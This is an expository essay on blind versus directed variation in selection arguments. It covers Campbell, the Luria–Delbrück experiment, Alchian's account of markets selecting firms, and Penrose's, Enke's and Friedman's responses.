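# Deliberate engineering versus blind variation in selection arguments about firms and algorithms

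## Selection arguments and what "blind" variation means

A selection argument explains why some behaviours are common in a population by how well they survive and spread, whatever the actors intended. Biologists make such arguments about organisms, and economists have made them about firms since at least 1950. They can also apply to algorithms, including AI agents, if people keep the ones that perform well and drop the rest. Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* gives a simple economic case. In it, wages rise across a trade, and every businessman tells an investigator that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of staying in business. Once some of the others have closed, the trade's average ratio of labour to capital can be lower even though no firm changed its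 own.

The argument needs three premises. Firms must differ in the trait, here the ratio of labour to capital (variation). The difference must affect how long they last or how fast they grow (selection). And a firm must keep its ratio from one year to the next, or pass it on to branches and imitators (inheritance). The last premise is easy to overlook. If every firm drew a new ratio at random each year, one year's closures would have no effect on the next year's ratios, however harsh they were. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, regard variation, selection and inheritance as the core principles for explaining any complex population of varied, replicating entities, in nature or in society. They hold that these principles can be used even where people act intentionally, but never suffice on their own.

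The objection from design is that managers and engineers choose changes because they expect them to work, so planning, rather than competition, explains most of the survivors' traits. The strength of this objection depends on what makes a change "blind", a term that has caused much confusion.

### A definition of blindness

The phrase "blind variation and selective retention" comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who used it in the title of a 1960 article on creative thought. He proposed that a thinker produces many trial ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) reports that Campbell never defined blindness precisely. He offered examples and a few criteria, and in 1974 he tried to replace the word with "unjustified", but the change did not last. *Where Guesses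 Come From*, by the philosophers Stein and Lipton (1989), defines the biological version more precisely, saying that the likelihood of a mutation does not correlate with the benefit or harm it would bring the organism. Applied to firms and algorithms, this means variation is blind when a new variant's chance of appearing is unrelated to its chance of success, and directed when variants that would succeed are more likely to appear.

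Alchian drew the same distinction ten years before Campbell, without using the word "blind". He wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. He granted that the two are probably connected, and asked what an economist could still predict if the connection were weak.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose there are *n* possible variants. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that variant *i* is the next one tried, and *wᵢ* its success if someone tries it. Then the expected success of the next trial is

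Σ *pᵢwᵢ* = *w̄* + *n* · cov(*p*, *w*),

where *w̄* is the plain average success over all *n* variants. Under blind variation the covariance is zero, and the next trial does no better on average than a variant picked evenly from the list. Any improvement in the population must then come from selection. Under directed variation the second term is positive, and the trials are better than average before selection has done anything. The term can also be negative. A designer who is wrong in a systematic way is misdirected, which is different from being blind.

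The formula also shows that blindness does not require equal probabilities. Suppose managers choose among four staffing levels, two that would succeed and two that would fail. They try one good level and one bad level with probability 40% each, and the other two with probability 10% each. The chance of trying a good level is still 50%, the same as if all four levels were equally likely.

Nor does blindness require chance. A program that tries every setting from 1 to 1,000 in order involves no randomness, and each of its steps has a perfectly good cause. It is still blind if the order has nothing to do with which settings work. Simonton includes systematic search of this kind among the procedures that produce blind variations, and traces the inclusion to Campbell. (Simonton had himself equated "blind" with "random" in earlier work. He now calls that change to the theory unwarranted, since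 Campbell never asked for randomness.)

Some readers of Campbell use "blind" much more broadly. The blog essay *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* criticizes a reading that counts even a deterministic program as blind if its rules of thumb might be wrong. That reading seems too broad for the dispute about firms, because any human plan might be wrong, so all variation would be blind and the critics would lose by definition. The useful question is how often the rules of thumb are right compared with an even random draw.

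Blindness is therefore a matter of degree. Simonton measures it with a number *v*, between 0 and 1, for how much a single thinker knows in advance about a variant's usefulness. At *v* = 0 the thinker is ignorant, at about 0.5 he is making an educated guess, which can be equally guided and blind, and at 1 he knows. When James Watson fitted models of the four DNA bases together to see how they paired, he knew that one of four combinations had to work but not which, so Simonton puts *v* at about 0.25 for each.

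This number describes what one person knows, whereas the covariance above describes how a process behaves over many trials. Simonton points out that a lucky guesser and an expert may both try the right thing first and see it succeed, differing only in what they knew beforehand. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from one success about whether the variation behind it was blind.

It also makes sense to call a change blind only with respect to a particular trait and environment. A firm that reorganises to save on wages may direct its changes quite well toward lower labour costs, but those changes can still be blind with respect to how the firm would fare under a tariff that nobody expected.

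### The Luria–Delbrück experiment

Biologists once faced the same question about bacteria. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) found a way to answer it without watching any variant arise. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the cells die. Between one in a hundred million and one in a hundred thousand survive and found colonies, and their descendants are resistant too.

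One hypothesis is that contact with the virus gives each cell a small chance of acquiring an immunity that it then passes on. Resistance would appear where it is needed, so this would be directed variation and also Lamarckian inheritance (the passing on of traits acquired during life). The other hypothesis is that mutations to resistance occur while the culture is growing, before any virus is present, and the virus only kills the cells that lack them. Testing the survivors cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because their offspring are resistant either way.

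Luria and Delbrück saw that the number of resistant colonies should vary more between cultures under one hypothesis than under the other. If immunity arises on contact, each survival is an independent rare event, so the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If mutations arise during growth, the number of resistant cells depends heavily on when they happen. A cell that mutates ten generations before the test leaves about a thousand resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the end leaves only itself. Early mutations are rarer because there are fewer cells to mutate. On average the two effects cancel, so each generation contributes equally to the expected number of resistant cells. But in any actual set of cultures, most will have few resistant cells or none, and a few will have an enormous number, a pattern Luria and Delbrück compared to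 a slot machine's occasional jackpots.

They calculated that the variance should be roughly *M*/ln *M* times the mean, where *M* is the total number of mutations across all the cultures. For a hundred mutations, that is about 22 times the mean.

First they checked that their counting method did not add scatter. Ten samples from a single culture gave a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, close to the equal mean and variance of a Poisson distribution. Then they grew and sampled separate cultures, each started from a few hundred cells or fewer. Nine such cultures gave a mean of 26.8 and a variance of 1,217, with 3 colonies from one culture and 125 from another. In a larger run of 87 cultures, the mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431, and 29 of the cultures had no resistant bacteria.

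These numbers rule out the idea that survivors were a random sample of cells that became immune on contact. They fit the mutation hypothesis reasonably well, though the spread was even greater than the theory predicted in all but one experiment. Luria and Delbrück attributed part of the excess to a few unusually early mutations, and suggested that actively growing cells might also mutate more often than crowded ones. Mutations can still be blind with respect to the virus even if their rate varies, for physical reasons, with the state of the culture.

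The same question applies to the trade in which wages rose. Did the firms with little labour exist before the rise, or did they appear afterwards because of it? Old records might answer this directly, but the answer would be weaker evidence than it is for bacteria, because a variant that people introduced before the rise may still have been directed. A manager may have cut his workforce early because he expected wages to rise, whereas a bacterium in a flask can't anticipate a virus.

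### Three hard cases

Suppose a manager is confident that firms with short names attract better staff, and renames his company accordingly. If his theory has no connection with success, his action is blind even though it is deliberate, since he would have been just as likely to take it had it been harmful. Simonton has a category for variations like this, which their originators believe to be well informed but which turn out not to work. Alchian made the corresponding point about whole populations. Under uncertainty, people who study the best available evidence still reach different conclusions, and their choices taken together may look just like choices made at random. Managers' intentions therefore do not by themselves undermine a selection argument. A critic has to show that those intentions correlate with success.

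A random search inside a well-chosen range is harder to classify. Suppose a machine has 1,000 possible settings, of which 50 work. An engineer's experience leads her to consider only 100 of them, including 40 that work, and she then picks from those 100 at random. Her search is blind within that range but strongly directed relative to all 1,000 settings, because each pick has a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for a random pick from all 1,000. A claim that a search is blind is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range.

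Stein and Lipton discuss this case at length because it is the standard objection to Campbell. A scientist's new hypotheses are not a random sample of all possible statements; a chemist puzzled by one compound starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds. Stein and Lipton call anything that narrows the field in this way a heuristic, and they compare heuristics to preadaptations in biology. A half-wing is no good for flying, but it may have helped an animal trap insects, and once it existed, a full wing was a much shorter step away. They argue that most heuristics are likewise left over from earlier trials that were largely blind. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, makes the same argument about practical knowledge in general.

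This may well be right as history, but it helps selection arguments less than it seems to. The engineer's trials today are eight times as likely to succeed as an even draw, wherever her experience came from. Predictions of how machine settings will change over the next few years have to include that bias, because a model with blind variation over all 1,000 settings would get the speed of improvement badly wrong.

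In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a web page and keeps the version that sells more. The test looks like blind variation largely because of this random assignment, which determines who sees which page but not how the versions were produced. They may be guesses or the work of a designer who is usually right. Still, the fact that the company runs a test suggests that its designers cannot reliably pick the winner. Simonton treats a clinical trial of three treatments that nobody has evaluated before as blind variation for much the same reason.

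The test also puts selection inside the company. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, similarly urged governments to try out social programmes, learn whether they work, and then keep, copy, change or drop them according to their apparent effect on several imperfect criteria. If the company judges its pages by clicks, the pages it launches are directed with respect to profit if clicks go together with profit, even if the designers chose their ideas at random; otherwise, the pages are as blind with respect to profit as they were before testing. Selection at one level can therefore supply directed variation to the next, but only as far as the two levels reward the same thing.

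### What "deliberate" can mean

Critics of selection arguments usually object that changes in firms or algorithms are deliberate. "Deliberate" can refer to at least five properties, and a change can have some without the others. Each property raises a different question for a selection argument.

- Intention: did anyone aim at a result? The manager with the useless theory did.
- Foresight: how closely did the designer's expectation of success match the success the variant later had? This is the property that bears most directly on blindness.
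- Redesign during life: does a firm or agent change its own traits while it exists, or does the population change only as some members replace others? Frequent redesign can undermine the premise that a trait lasts long enough for selection to spread it.
- Inheritance of what was learned: do successors receive the changes that a firm or agent made during its life, or do they start again from the original design?
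- Control over who survives: does a person with aims of her own decide which variants continue, as a breeder does in domestication, or does that depend on the profits and losses of a market that nobody directs?

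## Alchian's argument that markets select firms without foresight

Alchian wrote his paper towards the end of a long dispute about how businessmen set prices and hire workers. In the standard theory, marginal analysis, a firm expands until one more unit of output adds as much to its costs as to its revenue, because that is where profit is greatest. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) describes the surveys that seemed to contradict this. In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch questioned 38 firms and found that a high proportion set prices by estimating their average cost and adding a percentage. In 1946 Richard Lester asked American companies how they reacted when their costs rose relative to those of their rivals. Their most frequent answer was to make production more efficient, and their least frequent was to cut output and employment, which should come first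 according to the theory. Fritz Machlup replied that questionnaires are unreliable and that the theory does not require businessmen to do the calculations. He compared them to a driver who judges when to overtake a truck without calculating speeds and distances, a comparison he later recalled in *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967).

Alchian taught at the University of California at Los Angeles and also worked for RAND, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force, where Hitch ran the economics division. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, argues that his work at RAND convinced him that uncertainty was the main obstacle to marginal analysis. One of his studies tested the formulas that contractors used to predict how much labour each successive aeroplane would take. For a run of 1,000 planes, the average error was 25%. A planner has no objective basis for choosing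 between two programmes whose predicted costs differ by less than that. Alchian thought of the selection argument while teaching Lester's and Machlup's articles. He later called both positions irrelevant, because the predictions of marginal analysis could hold whether or not businessmen think in its terms.

### What a firm needs in order to survive

Alchian begins with a point he credits to the economist Gerhard Tintner, that under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose a firm must choose between two contracts. One is equally likely to make the firm £40,000 or lose it £20,000, and the other will bring in between £4,000 and £8,000, with an average of £6,000. The risky contract has the higher average, £10,000, but it may turn out much better or much worse than the safe one. The firm can't choose between them at the start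 of the year just by following the instruction "maximize profits", because it won't know until the end of the year which would have paid more.

Alchian rejects the alternative of maximizing average profit because it ignores the spread of outcomes, and so assumes away the uncertainty. He goes too far in calling profit maximization "meaningless" as a guide, since a firm that knew the odds could follow the average-profit rule. But firms often don't know the odds, as the aeroplane study showed, and two competent managers may estimate them differently.

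To survive in the market, a firm only has to make a profit, whatever reasoning led it there. Suppose a thousand firms take the risky contract, another thousand take the safe one, and any loss closes a firm. After a year, all the safe firms are still in business, but only about 500 of the others are. More firms have survived with the contract that has the lower average profit. Yet the most profitable firms all took the risk, and an observer might credit their managers with good judgement. Alchian expected this to be common. He wrote that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts.

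A firm's profits also depend on how well its actual rivals perform. Alchian compares this to a race, where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Survival therefore shows that a firm did better than its rivals, but not necessarily that it did well.

### The travellers and the wage rise

Alchian first asks what an economist could predict if firms had no foresight at all, an extreme case he calls unreal but useful. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be once everyone else has run out of fuel. If the petrol is then moved to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive on. The traffic seems to have switched roads, although nobody has changed route. Alchian calls this adoption,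 because the environment selects those who happen to fit. It would have been adaptation if the travellers had changed roads to find petrol.

The stranded travellers wait with empty tanks, so every road still has people on it when the petrol moves, but in real markets a bankrupt firm usually disappears. If conditions change a second time, the types of firm that would now do well may no longer exist, and the prediction will hold only if people keep founding new firms of many kinds.

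One reason the travellers can't learn what the economist knows is that the economist does not have to forecast. He can work out which firms would do better if wages rose and which if they fell, without knowing which will happen. A manager may understand this just as well, but he has to choose a workforce before he finds out. Once wages have risen, though, he can see what the economist sees, and it is harder to assume that he will do nothing.

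In the wage example, suppose a trade has 100 firms with the same number of machines each. Forty use two workers per machine, forty use three and twenty use four, for an average of 2.8. Wages rise, and firms with more workers per machine close more often, leaving 36, 30 and 10 firms in the three groups. The average among the survivors is about 2.66, although none of them changed its workforce. Their managers could truthfully report making no adjustment, which is why Alchian held that questionnaires cannot test the theory.

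It answers Lester's questionnaire well, but Lester had other evidence. Mongin reports that Lester was puzzled because employment in some Southern industries had grown faster than in the North after a minimum wage raised Southern labour costs. Selection against firms with many workers should have had the opposite effect, so explaining these figures by selection requires another factor that outweighed it, such as faster growth in demand.

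In the wage example, Alchian also assumes that firms with less labour per machine will have lower costs after the wage rise, but the rise guarantees only that their costs go up by less. Suppose the cheapest ratio falls from three workers per machine to two and a half, while every firm has between one and two. The firms with the most workers per machine still have the lowest costs, so selection will raise the average ratio even though labour has become more expensive. Alchian allowed for such cases, writing that confidence in the predicted effects of higher taxes or minimum wages depends on how close firms were to the best arrangement beforehand.

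### The coin-tossing Parisians

Alchian argues that luck alone could keep some firms successful for a long time, so the existence of old, successful firms does not refute his argument. He illustrates this with a game that he attributes to the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and match coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. Alchian says that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand years.

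These figures can be checked. The chance that two players have never been level in 2*m* tosses is about

1/√(π*m*).

Ten years of play is about 105 million tosses, so the chance that a pair is still playing is about 1 in 12,850, and about 80 of the original million pairs would be left. A thousand years has a hundred times as many tosses, which cuts the number of remaining pairs by a factor of ten, to about 8. Alchian's figures are a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

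The formula also shows that the failure rate falls with age. Half the pairs stop at the second toss, but a pair that has lasted ten years has a 71% chance of lasting another ten. So a lower failure rate among old firms would not prove that they have learned anything.

The number of firms that would survive by luck depends on how often they gamble. With one toss a day instead of one a second, about 4,200 of the million pairs would last a century. Alchian says nobody can infer anything from a firm's age without knowing how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. He adds that the real world may have fewer long-lived firms than luck would produce. The game shows that long life is weak evidence of skill, but not that luck explains any actual firm's long life.

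The Parisian example also exposes a difficulty for selection. The winners share no trait that the losers lack, so no behaviour becomes more common as the losers drop out. Uncertainty therefore weakens selection as well as foresight. If the outcomes of good and bad policies overlap so much that a manager cannot tell the policies apart, many firms with bad policies will survive and many with good ones will fail.

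### Firms as molecules

A market has an advantage over a single manager because many firms try policies at once, and differences that one firm could never detect may show up in the average. Levallois argues that Alchian phrased this idea in the language of biology but that its logic comes from statistical mechanics, which derives the steady temperature and pressure of a gas from the erratic motion of its molecules. Similarly, the average firm in a trade may be predictable even when each individual firm is not.

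The textual evidence for this is good. In a footnote, Alchian writes that atoms and electrons do not know the laws of nature, and that the similarity of his argument to statistical mechanics, "as well as biological evolution, is not mere coincidence." Levallois also quotes a November 1949 letter to Milton Friedman, who refereed the paper, in which Alchian said he was trying to bring the methods of both sciences into economics. In 1953, replying to the economist Edith Penrose's criticism of the biological analogy, Alchian wrote that his theory did not depend on it.

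Still, the theory of gases supplies only part of the argument, because molecules, unlike firms, are not eliminated for moving in the wrong direction. Averaging can explain why an industry behaves regularly, but differences in survival are needed to explain which way it changes. Levallois recognises this and traces the survival part of the argument to Ronald Fisher's statistical account of natural selection. Alchian had studied Fisher's methods as a student.

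Averaging also requires many firms whose mistakes are largely independent. Machlup notes a similar limit in his driving analogy. Fog generally slows traffic, but if only a few cars are on the road, their drivers may all be confident enough not to slow down. A prediction about an industry with four firms may be wrong for the same reason.

### Purpose returns to the model

After showing what selection could do with random behaviour, Alchian adds purposeful behaviour. Firms that cannot calculate the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He uses this to explain conventional mark-ups, which Hall and Hitch had found hard to square with the theory. He thinks such rules, though they look irrational, are "codified imitations of observed success." They also protect managers, who would find it harder to excuse a failure that came from their own decision.

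Imitation can produce new behaviour by accident. A firm that copies a rival badly may acquire some feature the rival lacks, do well because of it, and be imitated in turn. Other firms innovate on purpose, hoping for great success or trying to avoid failure. Alchian names imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

Imitation lets a successful policy spread faster than it could through closures alone, but it also makes firms' mistakes less independent. If a whole trade copies one lucky firm, every firm makes the same error, so the errors no longer average out and selection has less variety to work on.

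Alchian is more doubtful about trial and error. It can lead a firm to the best policy only if the firm can compare the result of each trial with the results of other actions, and if every step towards the best policy is an improvement. He compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm also can't compare the results of its trials. If sales rise after a change of policy, the cause may be the policy or a general boom. He concludes that success in the economic system emerges from the trial of many firms at once, and that no single firm can find it by a converging search.

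Alchian seems too pessimistic about firms that can try two policies at the same time. An A/B test compares two web pages fairly because a boom affects both. But a firm that keeps only immediate improvements can still get stuck with a policy that is better than similar ones but worse than the best available.

Alchian says that motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary. In the wage example, managers may notice that labour has become expensive and cut their workforces, or they may do nothing while the firms with the most workers decline. The average workforce falls in both cases, so the prediction is robust, but we cannot tell from the fall which of the two happened.

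In a footnote, Alchian warns against seeing that the surviving firms suit their new conditions and concluding that they changed, when perhaps the other firms disappeared. He calls this mistake economic "Lysenkoism", after Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who taught that plants pass on changes that the environment has produced in them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook that firms changed, because firms that adapted would fit the new conditions equally well.

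### The two probabilities

Alchian ends with the two probabilities that decide how common a behaviour becomes. If *pᵢ* is the chance that a new firm is of type *i*, and *wᵢ* the chance that it then survives, the type's expected share of the survivors is roughly

*pᵢwᵢ* / Σ *pⱼwⱼ*.

He doesn't estimate how strongly the two are related, though it matters a great deal. Suppose lean firms, with little labour per machine, have an 80% chance of surviving and heavily staffed firms have a 40% chance. The table shows the result of one round of closures for different ways founders might choose between the two types.

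| How founders choose | Lean share of new firms | Lean share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to what survives | 50% | 67% |
| With good foresight | 90% | 95% |
| On a mistaken theory | 20% | 33% |

Selection raises the share of lean firms whatever founders know, but which type ends up more common depends on what they know. When founders follow a mistaken theory, heavily staffed firms still outnumber lean ones by two to one after the closures. With no new entrants, lean firms would catch up in a second round and take the lead in a third. But if new founders kept repeating the mistake, they would keep adding heavily staffed firms.

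When founders have good foresight, someone who relied on selection alone would correctly predict that most firms are lean but would be mostly wrong about why. Founders' choices make 90% of firms lean, and closures add only five percentage points. That person would also underestimate how quickly the trade adjusts to a wage rise, since founders would respond before any firm had closed. If every founder picked the best type, there would be nothing to select among, and the ordinary theory of profit-maximizing firms would be the right one to use. So a strong relation between the two probabilities does not make Alchian's prediction false, but it removes much of the reason to explain the result by selection.

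A different problem arises if nobody tries the best type, because its *p* is then zero and so is its share of the survivors, however well it would have done. Alchian suggests that random behaviour might be varied enough to include the best action, just as somebody will win on all eight races at a track if enough people bet at random. But with eight horses in each race, there are about 17 million possible sets of bets, so a winner is likely only if millions of people bet. Even two decisions with eight options each have 64 combinations, which is more than fifty firms could cover.

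Alchian claimed less for his argument than later accounts tend to. He warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting adaptation or adoption to lead to the action that perfect foresight would have chosen, and he wrote that success is selected from the actions people actually try. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian* presents the argument as explaining how profit-maximizing outcomes can emerge without firms trying to maximize. Levallois goes further, describing industries as tending, given enough time, to consist solely of maximizing firms. Friedman used the survival argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits.

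In the trade with 100 firms, suppose that the cheapest arrangement after the wage rise is one and a half workers per machine, but no firm uses it. If the firms keep their ratios, closures can bring the average number of workers per machine down towards two but never below it. The trade can do better only if someone tries a lower ratio, and the survival rates of the existing firms can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen.

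## Penrose's objection from conscious choice, and the replies

Edith Penrose answered Alchian in 1952 with "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm", published in the *American Economic Review*. She had recently taken a doctorate at Johns Hopkins under Fritz Machlup and was beginning the work on how firms grow that economists now mostly remember her for. *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* (Levallois, 2011) describes her article as an attack on three analogies. Two came from Kenneth Boulding, an unorthodox economist who borrowed from ecology and the study of organisms, and the third was Alchian's economic natural selection.

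Penrose wrote that she was less concerned with critiquing the theory analytically than with the value of reasoning by analogy. She thought people could not do without analogies that only add colour to a dull analysis. Other analogies use a familiar series of events to explain an unfamiliar one, which works only if the two have enough in common. She thought Alchian was using biology in this second way, and that firms and organisms are too different for it to work.

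Penrose's article and the exchange that followed in 1953 contain several arguments, which are worth separating because a good reply to one can leave another unanswered.

### Growth without a decision

Her main argument runs as follows:

1. A biological analogy explains what happens to organisms without mentioning anyone's decisions.
2. Firms grow and change because people decide to make them grow and change, usually in the hope of profit.
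3. An explanation that leaves out the main cause of an event is a bad explanation.
4. So biological analogies explain the growth of firms badly.

Penrose wrote that treating a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature was "downright obscurantism". She thought that calling innovations chance mutations left them essentially unexplained, whereas anyone can understand them as attempts by people to do something. She accepted that firms tend to grow, but in the theory she proposed in 1955, their growth depends on what the people who run them want.

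Alchian replied in 1953 that his references to biology were "merely expository", and that the theory stood without them. In her rejoinder Penrose quoted the summary of his 1950 article, which said that his approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". This was a fair point about the text, but the selection argument doesn't need biology. One can work out how the closures change the average workforce without knowing any evolutionary theory.

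A more serious weakness is that the argument does not distinguish a change in a trade from a change in a firm. Each manager decided how many workers to hire, and his reasons explain why his firm has two per machine. But nobody decided that the trade's average should fall, and Alchian wanted to explain the average. Penrose's argument therefore works well against explaining a single firm's growth by comparing the firm to an organism, but it works against Alchian only to the extent that the average moves because firms change how many workers they use per machine, rather than because some firms shrink or close.

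It also identifies something that selection leaves unexplained, since closures can't explain why firms with two workers per machine exist in the first place. For that, an economist has to know what managers tried and why, which is where Penrose wanted to start. Levallois reports that the philosopher Maurice Lagueux took her side, arguing that social sciences that ignored intentions would surrender their reason for existing to the natural sciences. That seems too strong, because an economist can ignore intentions when asking which firms will last and consider them when asking what firms will try next.

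Penrose herself became friendlier to evolutionary economics. Late in life she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion, and she no longer thought human deliberation could go unexplained.

### What the economist knows

Another of her arguments concerns knowledge. As Garcia Gojon (2023), in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, summarises it, Penrose thought that an economist who knows which firms will survive thereby knows how to make a profit. Spelled out, with the step about managers added, the argument is:

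1. Alchian's economist can tell which firms are likely to survive under given conditions.
2. Anyone who can tell this knows how to make a profit under those conditions.
3. Managers can learn what economists know.
4. So there is no good reason to assume that managers act blindly while the economist sees clearly.

Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. An economist may know that restaurants last longer if they waste less food. That knowledge isn't enough for the owner of a failing restaurant to work out which dishes to drop, or how to get her cooks to order less.

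How good this answer is depends on the trait. In the trade of 100 firms from the previous section, 90% of the firms with two workers per machine survived the wage rise, compared with 75% of those with three and 50% of those with four. A manager with four workers per machine who saw these figures would have a strong reason to copy the firms with two, whose staffing is easy to observe and often easy to imitate. Good kitchen management is hard to imitate even for someone who knows that it matters. So selection is more likely to be the main explanation for traits that people can recognise in successful firms but can't easily copy, and Alchian's own example of the workforce is not one of the best examples of such a trait.

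Managers who learned from the figures would also bring the average down, as would founders with good foresight. Penrose's argument is therefore consistent with Alchian's prediction but provides a rival explanation for it.

### Where competition comes from

Garcia Gojon thinks that Penrose made her best point in the rejoinder of 1953. She objected there that Alchian's theory needs intense competition to reach the results of standard economics, and that he had brought it in as a *deus ex machina*, the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to rescue the plot. Her reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

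1. Selection removes firms with high costs only if competition is intense.
2. Competition becomes intense because people found and expand firms in order to make profits.
3. If firms act at random, nobody in the theory is trying to make profits.
4. So the theory cannot account for the competition on which its predictions depend.

Organisms compete whether or not they want to, because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can support, but firms don't reproduce. Suppose a tariff keeps prices so high that even the firms with four workers per machine make money. None of the 100 firms has to close, so while the tariff lasts, the average stays at 2.8 workers per machine unless people enter the trade or expand in it until the price falls. They usually do so to make money.

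This argument seems right, but it shows only that selection in markets needs intention, not that it needs foresight. Owners can want profits, reinvest them and start new firms without knowing which level of staffing works best. Alchian could therefore accept that firms seek profit, as Penrose argued, and still explain which methods spread without assuming that anyone has this knowledge. He could not treat a market of purely random firms as more than an exercise, but he had already called that case unreal.

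*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) makes the same division in a much later model. Each firm can follow almost any fixed rule for what to buy and produce, sensible or not. But the owners plan with perfect foresight when they decide how much of a firm's revenue to spend on themselves and how much to reinvest. Because the owners save and invest deliberately, the model still has competition even when the firms' production rules are stupid.

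### Firms that change their surroundings

Penrose also held that firms try to change their environment to suit themselves, as well as adapting to it. A steel company may lobby for a tariff, advertise to change what builders want, or buy the rival that was undercutting it. An economist who assumes that conditions are fixed and works out which firms fit them may then find that the firms have changed those conditions.

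Beavers also change their environment by building dams, so this does not sharply separate firms from organisms. Nor does it rule out selection, because skill at lobbying may help a firm to survive. But it does make predictions less reliable. After a wage rise, the firms with the most workers have the most to lose, and so the most reason to ask the government for a wage subsidy. If they get one that offsets the rise, the average workforce need not fall. An economist could not have predicted this from the firms' costs alone, and would also need to know which firms were likely to lobby and how well.

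### The suspicion of conservative bias

Levallois argues that commentators have consistently ignored another part of Penrose's article, her suspicion that biological analogies have a conservative bias. She wrote that leaving the development of firms to laws of nature draws attention away from human decisions, ethics and public policy, and makes the growth of firms seem to have a "naturalness" and even inevitability. In a footnote she cited *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, Richard Hofstadter's 1944 history of how American writers used ideas such as the survival of the fittest. She took from it a remark by John D. Rockefeller (in fact his son, according to Levallois) comparing the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it. She granted that Alchian avoided the crudities of the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer and tried to avoid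 Spencer's value judgements, but she still thought the same basic objections applied.

Levallois connects this suspicion with events in Penrose's life. In March 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused Owen Lattimore, a colleague and friend of Penrose and her husband at Johns Hopkins, of being the top Soviet spy in the United States. Penrose became secretary of Lattimore's defence fund in January 1953, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the couple later that year. Levallois admits he has no direct evidence that any of this shaped the article, and claims only that her politics and her view of method were consistent. The events of 1953 can't have influenced the article because they came after it, though they can illustrate her convictions.

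The suspicion is a weak objection to Alchian, because whether heavily staffed firms close after a wage rise does not depend on who finds the answer convenient. Alchian also applied his argument to taxes and minimum wages, which are political decisions that change which firms survive, so he did not treat the conditions of survival as natural. The suspicion does have some force against people who infer that a firm must be efficient because it survived. Alchian had ruled out that inference by pointing out that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, but two of his allies were less cautious.

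### What Enke and Friedman added

The two allies were Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman. According to Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), Alchian wrote the 1950 article to clear up the issues for himself and his graduate students, and submitted it only after a good deal of prodding from Enke and encouraging remarks from Friedman.

Enke (1951) argued in *On maximizing profits* that under intense competition, only firms that come close to the best policy survive in the long run, whether they found it by skill or by luck. An economist can then predict what the whole trade will do "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits."

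Friedman went further in his 1953 defence of the standard theory. As Garcia Gojon recalls, he compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow as if they were trying to catch as much sunlight as possible, and to a billiard player who makes his shots as if he knew the geometry. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour could have any cause, including chance. A firm whose behaviour happens to agree with rational and informed maximization prospers and can expand, while any other firm loses resources and can keep going only with money from outside. He concluded that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximize profits.

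If no firm in the trade of 100 uses the cheapest arrangement, one and a half workers per machine, Alchian, Enke and Friedman would expect different results. Alchian's argument implies only that the average ratio will fall towards two. Enke would expect an average close to one and a half, but only in the long run and under intense competition, which would have to include new firms entering with lower ratios. On Friedman's approach, the economist simply assumes a ratio of one and a half and proceeds with the analysis. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a collection on evolutionary logics of strategy and organization, likewise calls Alchian's version much milder than Friedman's.

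The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to the last of these steps. If economists believe in profit maximization because firms that depart from it lose out in the market, he argued, they should build their theories on that process, which leads to maximization only in certain circumstances. Blume and Easley found his concern justified. In their model, firms can't borrow and can grow only out of their own earnings. Part of their analysis supports Friedman, because they proved that under reasonable conditions a firm that maximizes profits will drive out a less profitable one whose owner is equally patient.

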